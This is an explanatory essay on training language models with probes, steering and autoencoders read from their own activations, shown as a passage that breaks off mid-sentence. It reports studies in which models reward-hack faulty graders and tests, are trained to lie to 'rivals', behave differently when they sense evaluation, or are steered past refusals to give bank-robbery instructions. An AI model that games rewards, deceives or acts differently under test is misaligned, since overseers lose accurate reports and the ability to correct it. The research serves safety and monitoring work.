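# Training AI models on signals from their own internals: what it can and cannot do

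## What it means to train a model on its own internals

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it by comparing its output with, for example, a reference text, a human preference or the result of a software test, then adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it computes) so that the next output compares better. The comparison does not take into account the computation between input and output.

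To train a model on its own internals, a developer reads a concept, such as deceit or harmfulness, from the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, and uses that reading to change what the network learns. The tools for reading concepts come from interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. The training methods come from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The example throughout this section is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy and which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

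### Reading a concept from activations

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on a new list. These lists are called activations, and in a large model each one holds thousands of numbers per token. Single numbers rarely represent single concepts, but combinations of numbers often do. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with three neurons. If the activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) across many texts about cats, the line from zero to that point may be the "cat direction", and later activations that point roughly the same way suggest cats.

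The simplest way to find a direction for flattery is to average the model's activations over a set of flattering answers and over a set of candid ones, then subtract the candid average from the flattering one. The result, called the difference of means, is a concept direction, meaning a direction in activation space along which activations differ when the concept is present. If a toy layer's averages are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for flattery and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) for candour, the difference is (0.8, 0, 0.4). To score a new answer, we multiply its activations by these numbers, entry by entry, and add the products. An answer with activations (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) scores 0.68 and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.12, so the first looks more like flattery.

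A probe is a small classifier trained on the same labelled piles. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but training picks the weights that best separate the piles. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) built one to detect flattery from the activations of a reward model, a network that scores another model's answers. They trained a single layer on labelled answers from four datasets. For open-ended answers, they fed it the average of the activations over all tokens. Positive scores mean flattery and negative scores mean its absence.

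The two recipes can return different directions from the same data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe uses whatever separates the piles most accurately. The difference of means tracks how activations move when the concept changes, provided the piles differ in nothing else. This condition is easy to violate. If the flattering answers are also longer, for example, the direction from either recipe will partly reflect length.

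Unlike these two recipes, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need someone to name the concept first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few parts chosen from a very large set. These parts are called SAE features. For an experiment on chest X-rays, Fel and colleagues trained an SAE that turned lists of 768 numbers into 12,288 features, with only 64 active at once. People or another language model then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. These labels can be unreliable. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams have obtained different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

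A direction used to detect a concept in a model's activations may also be used to change the model's behaviour. This is called steering, and it means adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, use steering to test whether the network uses a direction. A direction that predicts flattery shows only a correlation, whereas a change in behaviour after steering is evidence that the network uses the direction. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) first locates sycophancy with linear probes and then steers along the directions the probes found. Steering can have unexpected effects. Papadatos and Freedman recount an earlier experiment on two Llama 2 models in which subtracting a sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy, but so did adding it. Steering does not change the weights, so its effect ends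 when the developer stops applying it.

Two measures of a probe's quality recur in this literature. For a probe that detects flattery, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen flattering answer higher than a randomly chosen candid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Balanced accuracy requires a cut-off score, and averages the share of flattering answers the probe flags with the share of candid answers it leaves unflagged. Plain accuracy can mislead when a concept is rare. If 2 answers in 100 are flattering, a probe that never flags any is 98% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. Neither AUROC nor balanced accuracy measures calibration, which is whether a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of flattery. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which used probes to supply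 rewards, selected the probes by AUROC and checked their calibration separately.

### How training changes the weights

Training starts from a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. Backpropagation works backward through the layers and computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the whole process repeats with new data.

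After a long first phase of training a model to predict ordinary text, developers usually move to supervised fine-tuning, in which they train it to predict good answers to prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that this method trains the model token by token, whereas preference training adjusts it based on whole responses and also shows it what to avoid.

Preference training uses pairs of answers in which a person, or another model, has marked one as better. The classic form first fits a reward model to these choices and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, skips the separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

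−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting point, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lowering this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the pairs the model currently ranks wrongly have the most weight. The formula doesn't include the reason an answer was better, so if raters tend to like agreement, the update reinforces agreement along with everything else they liked.

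In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, a scorer assigns each a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 4, 4, 6 and 6 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so they receive −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely.

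Both DPO and GRPO keep the model close to its starting point. Reinforcement learning usually does this with a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which grows as the probabilities the model assigns to text drift away from those of the reference model. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength, so a larger β allows less drift. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on the kind of answers it learned from, and its rewards become unreliable if the model being trained drifts too far. A probe should have the same weakness, since its makers fit it to activations from before training.

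### The loop, step by step

With these pieces, a full loop for flattery looks like this:

1. Run answers through the network and score their activations with the flattery probe. The activations may come from the model in training or from a frozen copy, an unchanging copy that serves only for reading.
2. Turn the score into a change in the training data, the activations, the loss or the reward.
3. Update the weights.
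4. Test behaviour without the probe. Does the model still praise a poem because the user likes it?
5. Test the probe. Does it still separate flattering answers from candid ones in the updated model?

The second step offers the most options. A developer can drop training examples that score high. She can also add the flattery direction to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the added direction already accounts for the flattery in the examples, there is less pressure on the weights to produce it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this kind of effect "explaining away" an unwanted concept. A third option is to subtract the score from the reward. Suppose that, of the four answers above, the two with a reward of 6 earned it through flattery and now lose 3 points each. The rewards become 4, 4, 3 and 3, and GRPO turns them into +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update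 now favors the other two answers.

Another option is to add a penalty to the loss. Fel and colleagues write the general form as task loss plus λ times a violation, where λ sets how much the violation counts. They distinguish an expression penalty, which increases with how strongly a concept appears in outputs or activations, from a reliance penalty, which increases with how much a decision depends on the concept. Under a reliance penalty, the network can still represent the concept. This matters in practice because a model has to represent harmfulness to refuse harmful requests. Similarly, it is fine for a reward model to detect that an answer agrees with the user, as long as it does not score the answer higher for that.

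Developers also choose whether gradients flow through the probe into the model. With a detached score, they don't, and the probe affects only the reward, so training can improve the reward only by changing which answers the model writes. With an attached score, they do, and training can also adjust the weights so that the probe's score for an answer falls while the answer stays the same. This is the most direct way to cause the outcome critics fear, in which training makes the probe stop working as a detector.

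Papadatos and Freedman ran a reduced version of the loop. They replaced the reward R with R − λS, where S is the flattery score, and set λ so that the flattery term varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward. A language model gave feedback on 300 poems, with prompts in which the user liked the poem, disliked it or expressed no view. They counted how often the feedback was warmer than under the neutral prompt when the user liked the poem and when the user disliked it, and measured flattery as the difference between the two counts. Flattery rose with the number of candidate answers, up to 32, when they picked the best answer by the original reward, and fell when they used the adjusted reward. They only selected among answers and never updated the language model, so the experiment doesn't show what sustained training would do to the probe.

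Prasad and colleagues used a model's own activations to train it to hallucinate less, meaning to present fewer false statements as fact. A stronger model with web search graded claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model, and its attempts to fix the false ones. The researchers trained probes to predict these grades from Gemma's activations. They then used the probes, running on a frozen copy of Gemma, to reward the model in training for retracting or correcting doubtful claims. Hallucinations fell by 58% and benchmark scores did not drop, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The other 48 came from corrections that the probes triggered while the model was in use.

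### Why look past the outputs

Developers may need to train on a model's internals because training objectives are usually underspecified, meaning that many settings of the weights reach the same loss while depending on different concepts. Nothing in such an objective steers gradient descent toward the setting the developer had in mind.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) retells a medical case in which a model that predicted risk for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers it. Patients with asthma did have lower risk in the records because they had received better care, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have endangered them. The paper also describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits, each with a grey patch in a corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training set but was random in the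 test set. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 55% on the test set.

The test was able to expose the patch from outputs alone because its designers knew about the patch and broke its link with the digit. If two rules agree on all available data, their outputs can distinguish them only on new inputs where they give different answers, and someone has to think of those inputs. Fel and colleagues make the same point with a program that screens résumés. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it. A developer could swap the gender and compare scores, but she would first have to suspect gender, and then change it without changing anything else.

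In a harder case, the open language model OLMo 3 becomes much more sycophantic during DPO, giving way more often when a user disputes its answer to a factual question. Fel and colleagues had a language model label the preference data and found that under 1% of the answers were sycophantic, with more of them among the rejected answers than the preferred ones. The suspected cause is how the pairs were made. A large model wrote the preferred answers and a small one wrote the rejected answers. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic, so training toward the difference between the two may pass on the trait even if no example shows it. Output tests caught the problem, but reading the data did not reveal its source, and filtering the data barely reduced it.

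Another motive is that activations sometimes hold information that answers lack. Zou and colleagues tested Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Choosing the option to which the model gave the highest probability was right 32% of the time on average, while reading a truthfulness direction from the activations was right up to 61% of the time. Asking the model in words how true each option was, which requires no access to internals, gave 47%, and for the middle-sized model this did about as well as reading the activations. Cost is a further motive, as Prasad and colleagues put the price of their probe rewards at about one-ninetieth that of the search-equipped grader.

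### Origins, and the case for "intentional design"

The earliest precursor is the attribution penalty, which penalizes a model according to what its predictions depend on. Ross and colleagues added a "right reasons" term to the usual "right answers" loss. An annotator marks parts of the input as irrelevant, and the term grows with the square of those parts' influence on the prediction. Marking the decoy patches in the corners of digit images as irrelevant kept the classifier from being misled by them. Zou and colleagues later introduced the term "representation engineering" for reading and steering concepts inside networks. One of their methods trains on internals by fine-tuning small add-on weight matrices so that the model's activations match its original activations shifted along a concept direction.

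In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire, where both Prasad's and Fel's teams work, published a programme for the field called *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The essay compares ordinary training to an open-loop controller, which acts without measuring the result. Developers train, evaluate, adjust the data and train again. A closed loop would measure what each example is about to teach and correct it immediately. In the essay's example, training a model on many arithmetic texts written in pirate speech improves its arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire compared the gradient with SAE features and found both lessons in it, along with incidental ones such as opening sentences with "So". A developer could then keep the arithmetic lesson and remove the others.

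According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate component from the gradient doesn't stop a model from learning pirate speech, because pirate speech still lowers the loss and later updates build it from other parts of the network. The essay's main principle is therefore "not to fight against gradient descent", which means changing the conditions of training so that the unwanted lesson no longer lowers the loss. The company counts its hallucination work as an example and reports that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. For the pirate case, it says that suitable algorithms exist but doesn't describe them, so the essay supports the principle with only one worked result.

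Goodfire's own leaders recommend limits on training a model on its internals. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, chief scientist Tom McGrath said that nobody should apply these methods to a frontier model at the current level of understanding, partly because other developers plan to keep interpretability as an independent check on finished models. Chief technology officer Dan Balsam advised against using them to make a model less deceptive. He preferred problems such as hallucination, where researchers can measure the outcome carefully and a failure does little harm.

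## When prompts and output checks are enough

A developer may not need to take on the risks of training on a model's internals. A prompt or run-time steering may produce the behaviour she wants without any training. If she needs to train, a classifier or language model that reads only the outputs can supply the signal. Its scores can filter data or serve as a reward, just as a probe's can.

### The alternatives

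A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, such as a request for honest feedback even when the user won't like it. It works on closed models because the developer only needs to be able to send text, and it adds a few tokens to each call. But a prompt doesn't show whether the model complied, and text later in the conversation can outweigh it. Developers can also use prompts in training. In inoculation prompting, for example, they request an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked to.

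Run-time steering requires access to activations, which vendors of closed models rarely give. Adding a direction takes almost no extra computation per token, but the developer has to tune its strength, because too much garbles the text. In its plain form, steering doesn't measure anything, so it applies the direction at the same strength whether or not the answer was going to be flattering.

An output classifier is a small model trained on labelled texts to recognise a trait such as flattery. It needs only the outputs and their labels, and it uses little enough compute to run on every answer. It can't detect anything that is absent from the text, and, like a probe, it can pick up accidental cues such as length.

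A language model acting as judge needs a written description of what to look for, but no labels. It can handle subtler properties than a small classifier and, with web search, check facts, but each answer takes at least one full model call. Its input is also only text, so, as in the résumé example, it can't determine what an answer depended on.

### Prompting against steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features for two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they built 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without, which the steering methods used to find a direction. For prompting, they had a language model write a request to include the concept, which they put before the user's instruction.

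The researchers then used each method to work the concept into answers to ten everyday instructions. A judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. For each steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. A separate test measured detection and included decoy texts that used a related word in a different sense.

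| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (for detection, a language model as judge) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning of small add-on matrices | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Classifier on word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

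Prompting scored highest at steering, and its lead was wider on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for difference of means stayed at 0.24. With every steering method, models followed instructions less well as steering strength increased.

The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may steer the model poorly. Similarly, using the labelled examples to choose the best SAE feature for each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

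In the detection test, the best internal methods beat the judge by about 0.01 and the word counts by less than 0.03. Since counting words worked almost as well, the concepts must have been plainly visible in the texts, which a language model wrote on request. The test can't show how the methods compare on a property that isn't visible in the text.

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the poor SAE scores on the features' automatic labels, and later work supports this. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the features of Gemma-2-9B with tags that Stack Exchange users had given their own posts. For example, a feature active mostly in posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. With these labels, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench for several forums. Part of the gain may come from the concepts being simpler, since prompting also did better than in the original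 benchmark.

Prompting still scored higher overall, but steering nearly matched it on the concept score, so most of the remaining gap must come from steered answers being less fluent or less relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. They also note that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

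That advantage should disappear when the model won't do what the prompt asks. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025; published in *Science* in February 2026), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues steered open models. They looked for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. To find "conspiracy theorist", they trained an algorithm to distinguish the activations for 100 prompts about conspiracies from those for 100 other prompts, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. When they strengthened a concept they called "anti-refusal", a model explained how to rob a bank. A plain request for such instructions normally fails because developers train models to refuse it.

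UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* also reports that steering can improve a model's abilities beyond what standard prompting achieves. One task that steering improved was translating Python code into C++. Finding and steering a concept reportedly took less than a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 examples. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude.

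Beaglehole and colleagues also found that monitors built on activations detected hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than models that judged outputs. In AxBench, the two approaches performed almost equally well. The advantage Beaglehole and colleagues found for hallucinations is probably because a judge model without the relevant fact may be unable to distinguish a false statement from a true one. This doesn't explain the result for toxic content, which is visible in the text.

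### Why the two can act alike

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an explanation of how prompts and steering combine. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, for example that it should answer as a certain persona or that it should not. Examples in the prompt count as evidence for the persona, while steering changes the odds from which the model starts. The two effects add up in the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a behaviour divided by the probability of its absence:

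log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The constants a, γ and α come from fitting the formula to data, and α makes each additional example have less effect.

To test the formula, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist or a psychopath. They also steered the model with a difference-of-means vector. At steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98.

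Because the effects add in log-odds, the same push can change the probability a little or a lot, depending on where it starts. Moving the log-odds from −4 to −2 raises the probability from 2% to 12%, while moving them from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73%. A model can therefore seem unaffected by a prompt or a steering direction and then change abruptly after a small addition. The formula also shows a weakness of steering as a safeguard, since steering against a persona only increases the number of examples needed to bring it out, and an attacker can supply more.

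If the account holds more widely, steering adds little where a prompt already works and helps most where a prompt falls just short. However, the pattern broke down at high steering strengths, and steering usually worked only in one or a few layers. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini. The experiments covered only behaviours with two options and only one way of finding steering directions.

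### A near-perfect probe that added almost nothing

An experiment from July 2026 tested whether a probe could give early warning of reward hacking, earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on sums such as 25 − 12 − 18. The grader was deliberately flawed and also accepted the result of treating every minus as a plus.

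At first the model never produced the wrong answer that the grader accepted, so training had nothing to reinforce. The researcher then made the sums longer, put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint and included an example of copying it. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

A linear probe on the activations separated hacked from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. But checking whether the answer matched the hint classified every answer correctly, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe also gave no useful early warning. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, its AUROC was 0.565, barely better than guessing.

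A probe would be more useful against a hack that looks like honest work, so the researcher changed the grader to require at least four lines of working. The grader didn't check whether those lines were correct, so the model could have invented the steps and ended with the hinted number. It almost never did, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already produces occasionally. The model's true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. A larger model might produce disguised hacks, and each result comes from a single training run. Still, for tasks with a checkable answer, the experiment suggests fixing the checker before building a probe.

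### Reading what the outputs leave out

The strongest evidence for examining a model's internals comes from properties that its text may not reveal. One is evaluation awareness, where a model represents its situation as a test. This matters because a model may behave better in a test than in real use. A judge reading the output can detect evaluation awareness only when the model mentions it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for unmentioned evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and describes it in a few hundred words at most. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the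 activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the error is smaller. The model under study stays frozen.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of texts that another Claude model had written. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions turned into gibberish even as reconstruction improved. The NLAs accounted for 30–40% of the variation in activations after training on the summaries, and 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

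Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined responses to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. It took 50 random tokens from each response and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations there. A response counted as aware of being tested if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. About 4% of real coding sessions met this standard, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The share exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

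There is no independent way to confirm that a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when it should. They compared tests with real use, and they also steered the model with the difference between its activations for a prompt announcing a test and for a matched control prompt. Adding this difference raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measured awareness. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, an exam question about a chemical spectrum became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

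The steering test is the most convincing of these because it changes the activations directly, without changing the prompt. In the other two, the text changes as well, and the verbalizer might infer from traces of an exam format that the text is a test, even if the model under study does not. The percentages are also not probabilities. On a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer, the model openly mentioned its suspicion in more responses than the NLA flagged.

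Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test might also work, as might a linear probe. They prefer the NLA to a follow-up question because the question relies on an honest answer and lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation.

NLA descriptions contain many false details, such as quotations that never appeared in the text. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across tokens and check them by other means. A description that reconstructs an activation well can still be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by comparing the reconstruction scores of true descriptions and alternatives. The true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. It scored higher in only 56–64% of comparisons with fluent descriptions that differed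 from it in one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%.

Newer versions make fewer false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) rewarded descriptions for capturing the range of activations that fit them instead of a single best guess, and found that false claims grew less during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced false claims, but found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

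### When internals earn their cost

A developer should start with a prompt if the model can do what she wants when asked, and with an output check if she can measure the property she cares about from the text. Internals are worth using when the outputs don't reveal that property. Before building anything into training, she can test whether they do by giving a judge and a simple text classifier the same labelled examples as the probe. If they do as well as the probe on new examples, as the string match did for the copied hint, she doesn't need the probe for detection.

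Using internals can also be worthwhile when a judge could do the job but costs too much, as with the search-equipped grader that Prasad and colleagues replaced with probes. This is a reason to use probes but not NLAs, which write about 500 tokens for each activation they describe. Training an NLA for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think running NLAs on every token during a large reinforcement learning run is infeasible, but that probes or SAEs might scale. An NLA could suggest what to look for, and a probe could then measure it with little compute.

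Finally, internals can help when the reason for an action matters, because the same output can have different causes, which may call for different remedies. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result, rather than planning to deceive the user. A separate method that traces which features influence an answer supported this account.

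Finding a reason this way is still unreliable. Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive, which showed up in odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and then had an AI auditor investigate it. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools.

When reading a model's internals works, it can lead directly to a fix in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the answer began, in one case before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected from this that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples.

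## Building an internal signal fit for training

A signal built from a model's internals has to detect the right concept, including on inputs unlike the examples used to build it. If a developer plans to train on the signal, the internal direction it measures should also affect the model's behaviour, because penalising something the model doesn't use won't change that behaviour.

### Defining the concept and collecting examples

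In practice, the labelled examples define the concept, whatever the developer calls it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) built a direction for reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. They started from 103 transcripts in which the model worked on programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests. A correct program fails these tests, so the model can pass only by cheating, for example by adding special code for the faulty cases. The model cheated in 42 of the transcripts.

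Another language model labelled the transcripts roughly sentence by sentence. In some of the sentences it labelled as hacking, the model that produced the transcript was only considering a hack, which it sometimes went on to reject. A direction built from such labels partly detects thinking about hacking. For one of their methods, Meek and colleagues therefore ran a second round of labelling and kept only sentences in which the model committed to the hack.

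The examples without the concept need as much care. Hacking sentences mostly come late in the model's reasoning, shortly before it edits a file or runs a command, so they differ from the rest of the reasoning in timing as well as in honesty. To deal with this, the researchers also labelled sentences in which the model declines to hack, which come at similar moments, and computed

direction = v_hack / ‖v_hack‖ − v_decline / ‖v_decline‖

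Here v_hack is the average activation over hacking sentences minus the average over the rest of the same transcript, and v_decline is the same for declining sentences. Dividing each vector by its length, ‖·‖, gives them equal weight. Comparing sentences within a transcript cancels whatever is specific to the task. Of the 42 hacked transcripts, 24 were used to compute the direction, 8 to choose settings and 10 to test the result.

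Some of the timing difference remained. The researchers built a separate direction for being close to an action, and its cosine with the hacking direction was −0.24 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This is probably because a model that declines to hack usually submits its failing program and stops, so the non-hacking end of the hacking direction partly represents finishing the task.

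### Examples that fit two concepts

If a probe's training examples fit two concepts equally well, they don't determine which one the probe learns to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a probe for truth. In a simple game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it lied to every rival. Jayabahu then trained probes to read the true bit from the activations just before the answer.

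A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The model is supposed to give allies the true bit and rivals the opposite one, so as a detector of the expected answer, the first probe scores 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 with rivals. Its 0.006 therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A developer who rewarded the model for giving the answer this probe scores as true would be rewarding it for lying to rivals.

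The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of its advantage. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may simply read a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation could still read the bit, but no model lied reliably in that version. The remedy also requires labelled examples of lying, which a developer may not have for a model she hasn't yet caught lying.

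Refitting the probe for each situation can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions about how to treat rivals, without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each instruction had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single frozen probe never fell below 0.875. For one instruction, both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Good results on familiar kinds of examples don't establish what a probe detects. A developer comparing several versions of a model should look at a frozen probe alongside the refitted ones.

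### Choosing the layer

The usual way to choose a layer is to fit a reader at several layers and keep the best. Meek and colleagues tried every fourth of the model's 64 layers and kept layer 35, which best separated hacking from declining on the eight transcripts reserved for such choices. The examples used to choose the layer should be different from those used for the final score. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports results for one set of reward-hacking probes on the same fifth of the data used to choose their layer, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they would on new data.

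The exact layer a probe reads often matters little. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose in advance a layer slightly before the middle of each of three models. When they later tried ten depths, the AUROC at that layer was on average within 0.004 of the best. But very early layers can fail for concepts that the model has to work out. In Jayabahu's experiments with Gemma, probes could read a binary value by layer 4 when the prompt stated it, but still performed at chance at layer 16 when the model had to infer it.

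### Why a good detector can be a poor training target

Suppose a toy layer consists of two numbers. Flattery raises the first by 1 on average and doesn't affect the second, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Among answers with the same amount of flattery, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the length of the answer. The best linear detector then points along

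Σ⁻¹Δ ∝ (1, −0.8)

where Δ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance matrix (with 1s on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere), and ∝ means "equal up to scale". This detector subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first. The second number carries no information about flattery by itself, but it shows how much of the first number is due to length, so subtracting it cancels noise. Flattery still raises the score by 1, while the variance of the score within each group falls from 1 to 0.36. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88. The price of this improvement is that the detector points about 39 degrees away from the difference of means.

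That angle becomes a problem in training. Suppose the model makes a decision by adding 0.8 times the first number to the second, so that flattery raises the result by 0.8. A reliance penalty along the detector's direction measures 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0 and so does not penalise this reliance, while a penalty along the difference of means measures the full 0.8. A penalty on the detector's score has a different weakness. The model could lower the score by raising only the second number, and still flatter as much as before.

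Fel and colleagues borrow terms from neuroimaging for this distinction. They call a direction fitted for detection a filter, and one that follows the concept itself, such as the difference of means, a pattern. In an SAE, the encoder, which computes how active a feature is, works as a filter, and the decoder, which writes the feature back into the activations, works as a pattern. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend the encoder for detection and the decoder for training.

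They compared the two kinds of direction on Waterbirds, a task in which an image classifier must tell land birds from waterbirds, although every training photo shows the bird against the background typical of its kind. They penalised the classifier for relying on the background and measured its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst. This worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the direction of a probe fitted to the same balanced images. In both cases they trained only the classifier on top of a frozen image network.

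The researchers also tried a range of directions, each of which maximises

R² × V^γ

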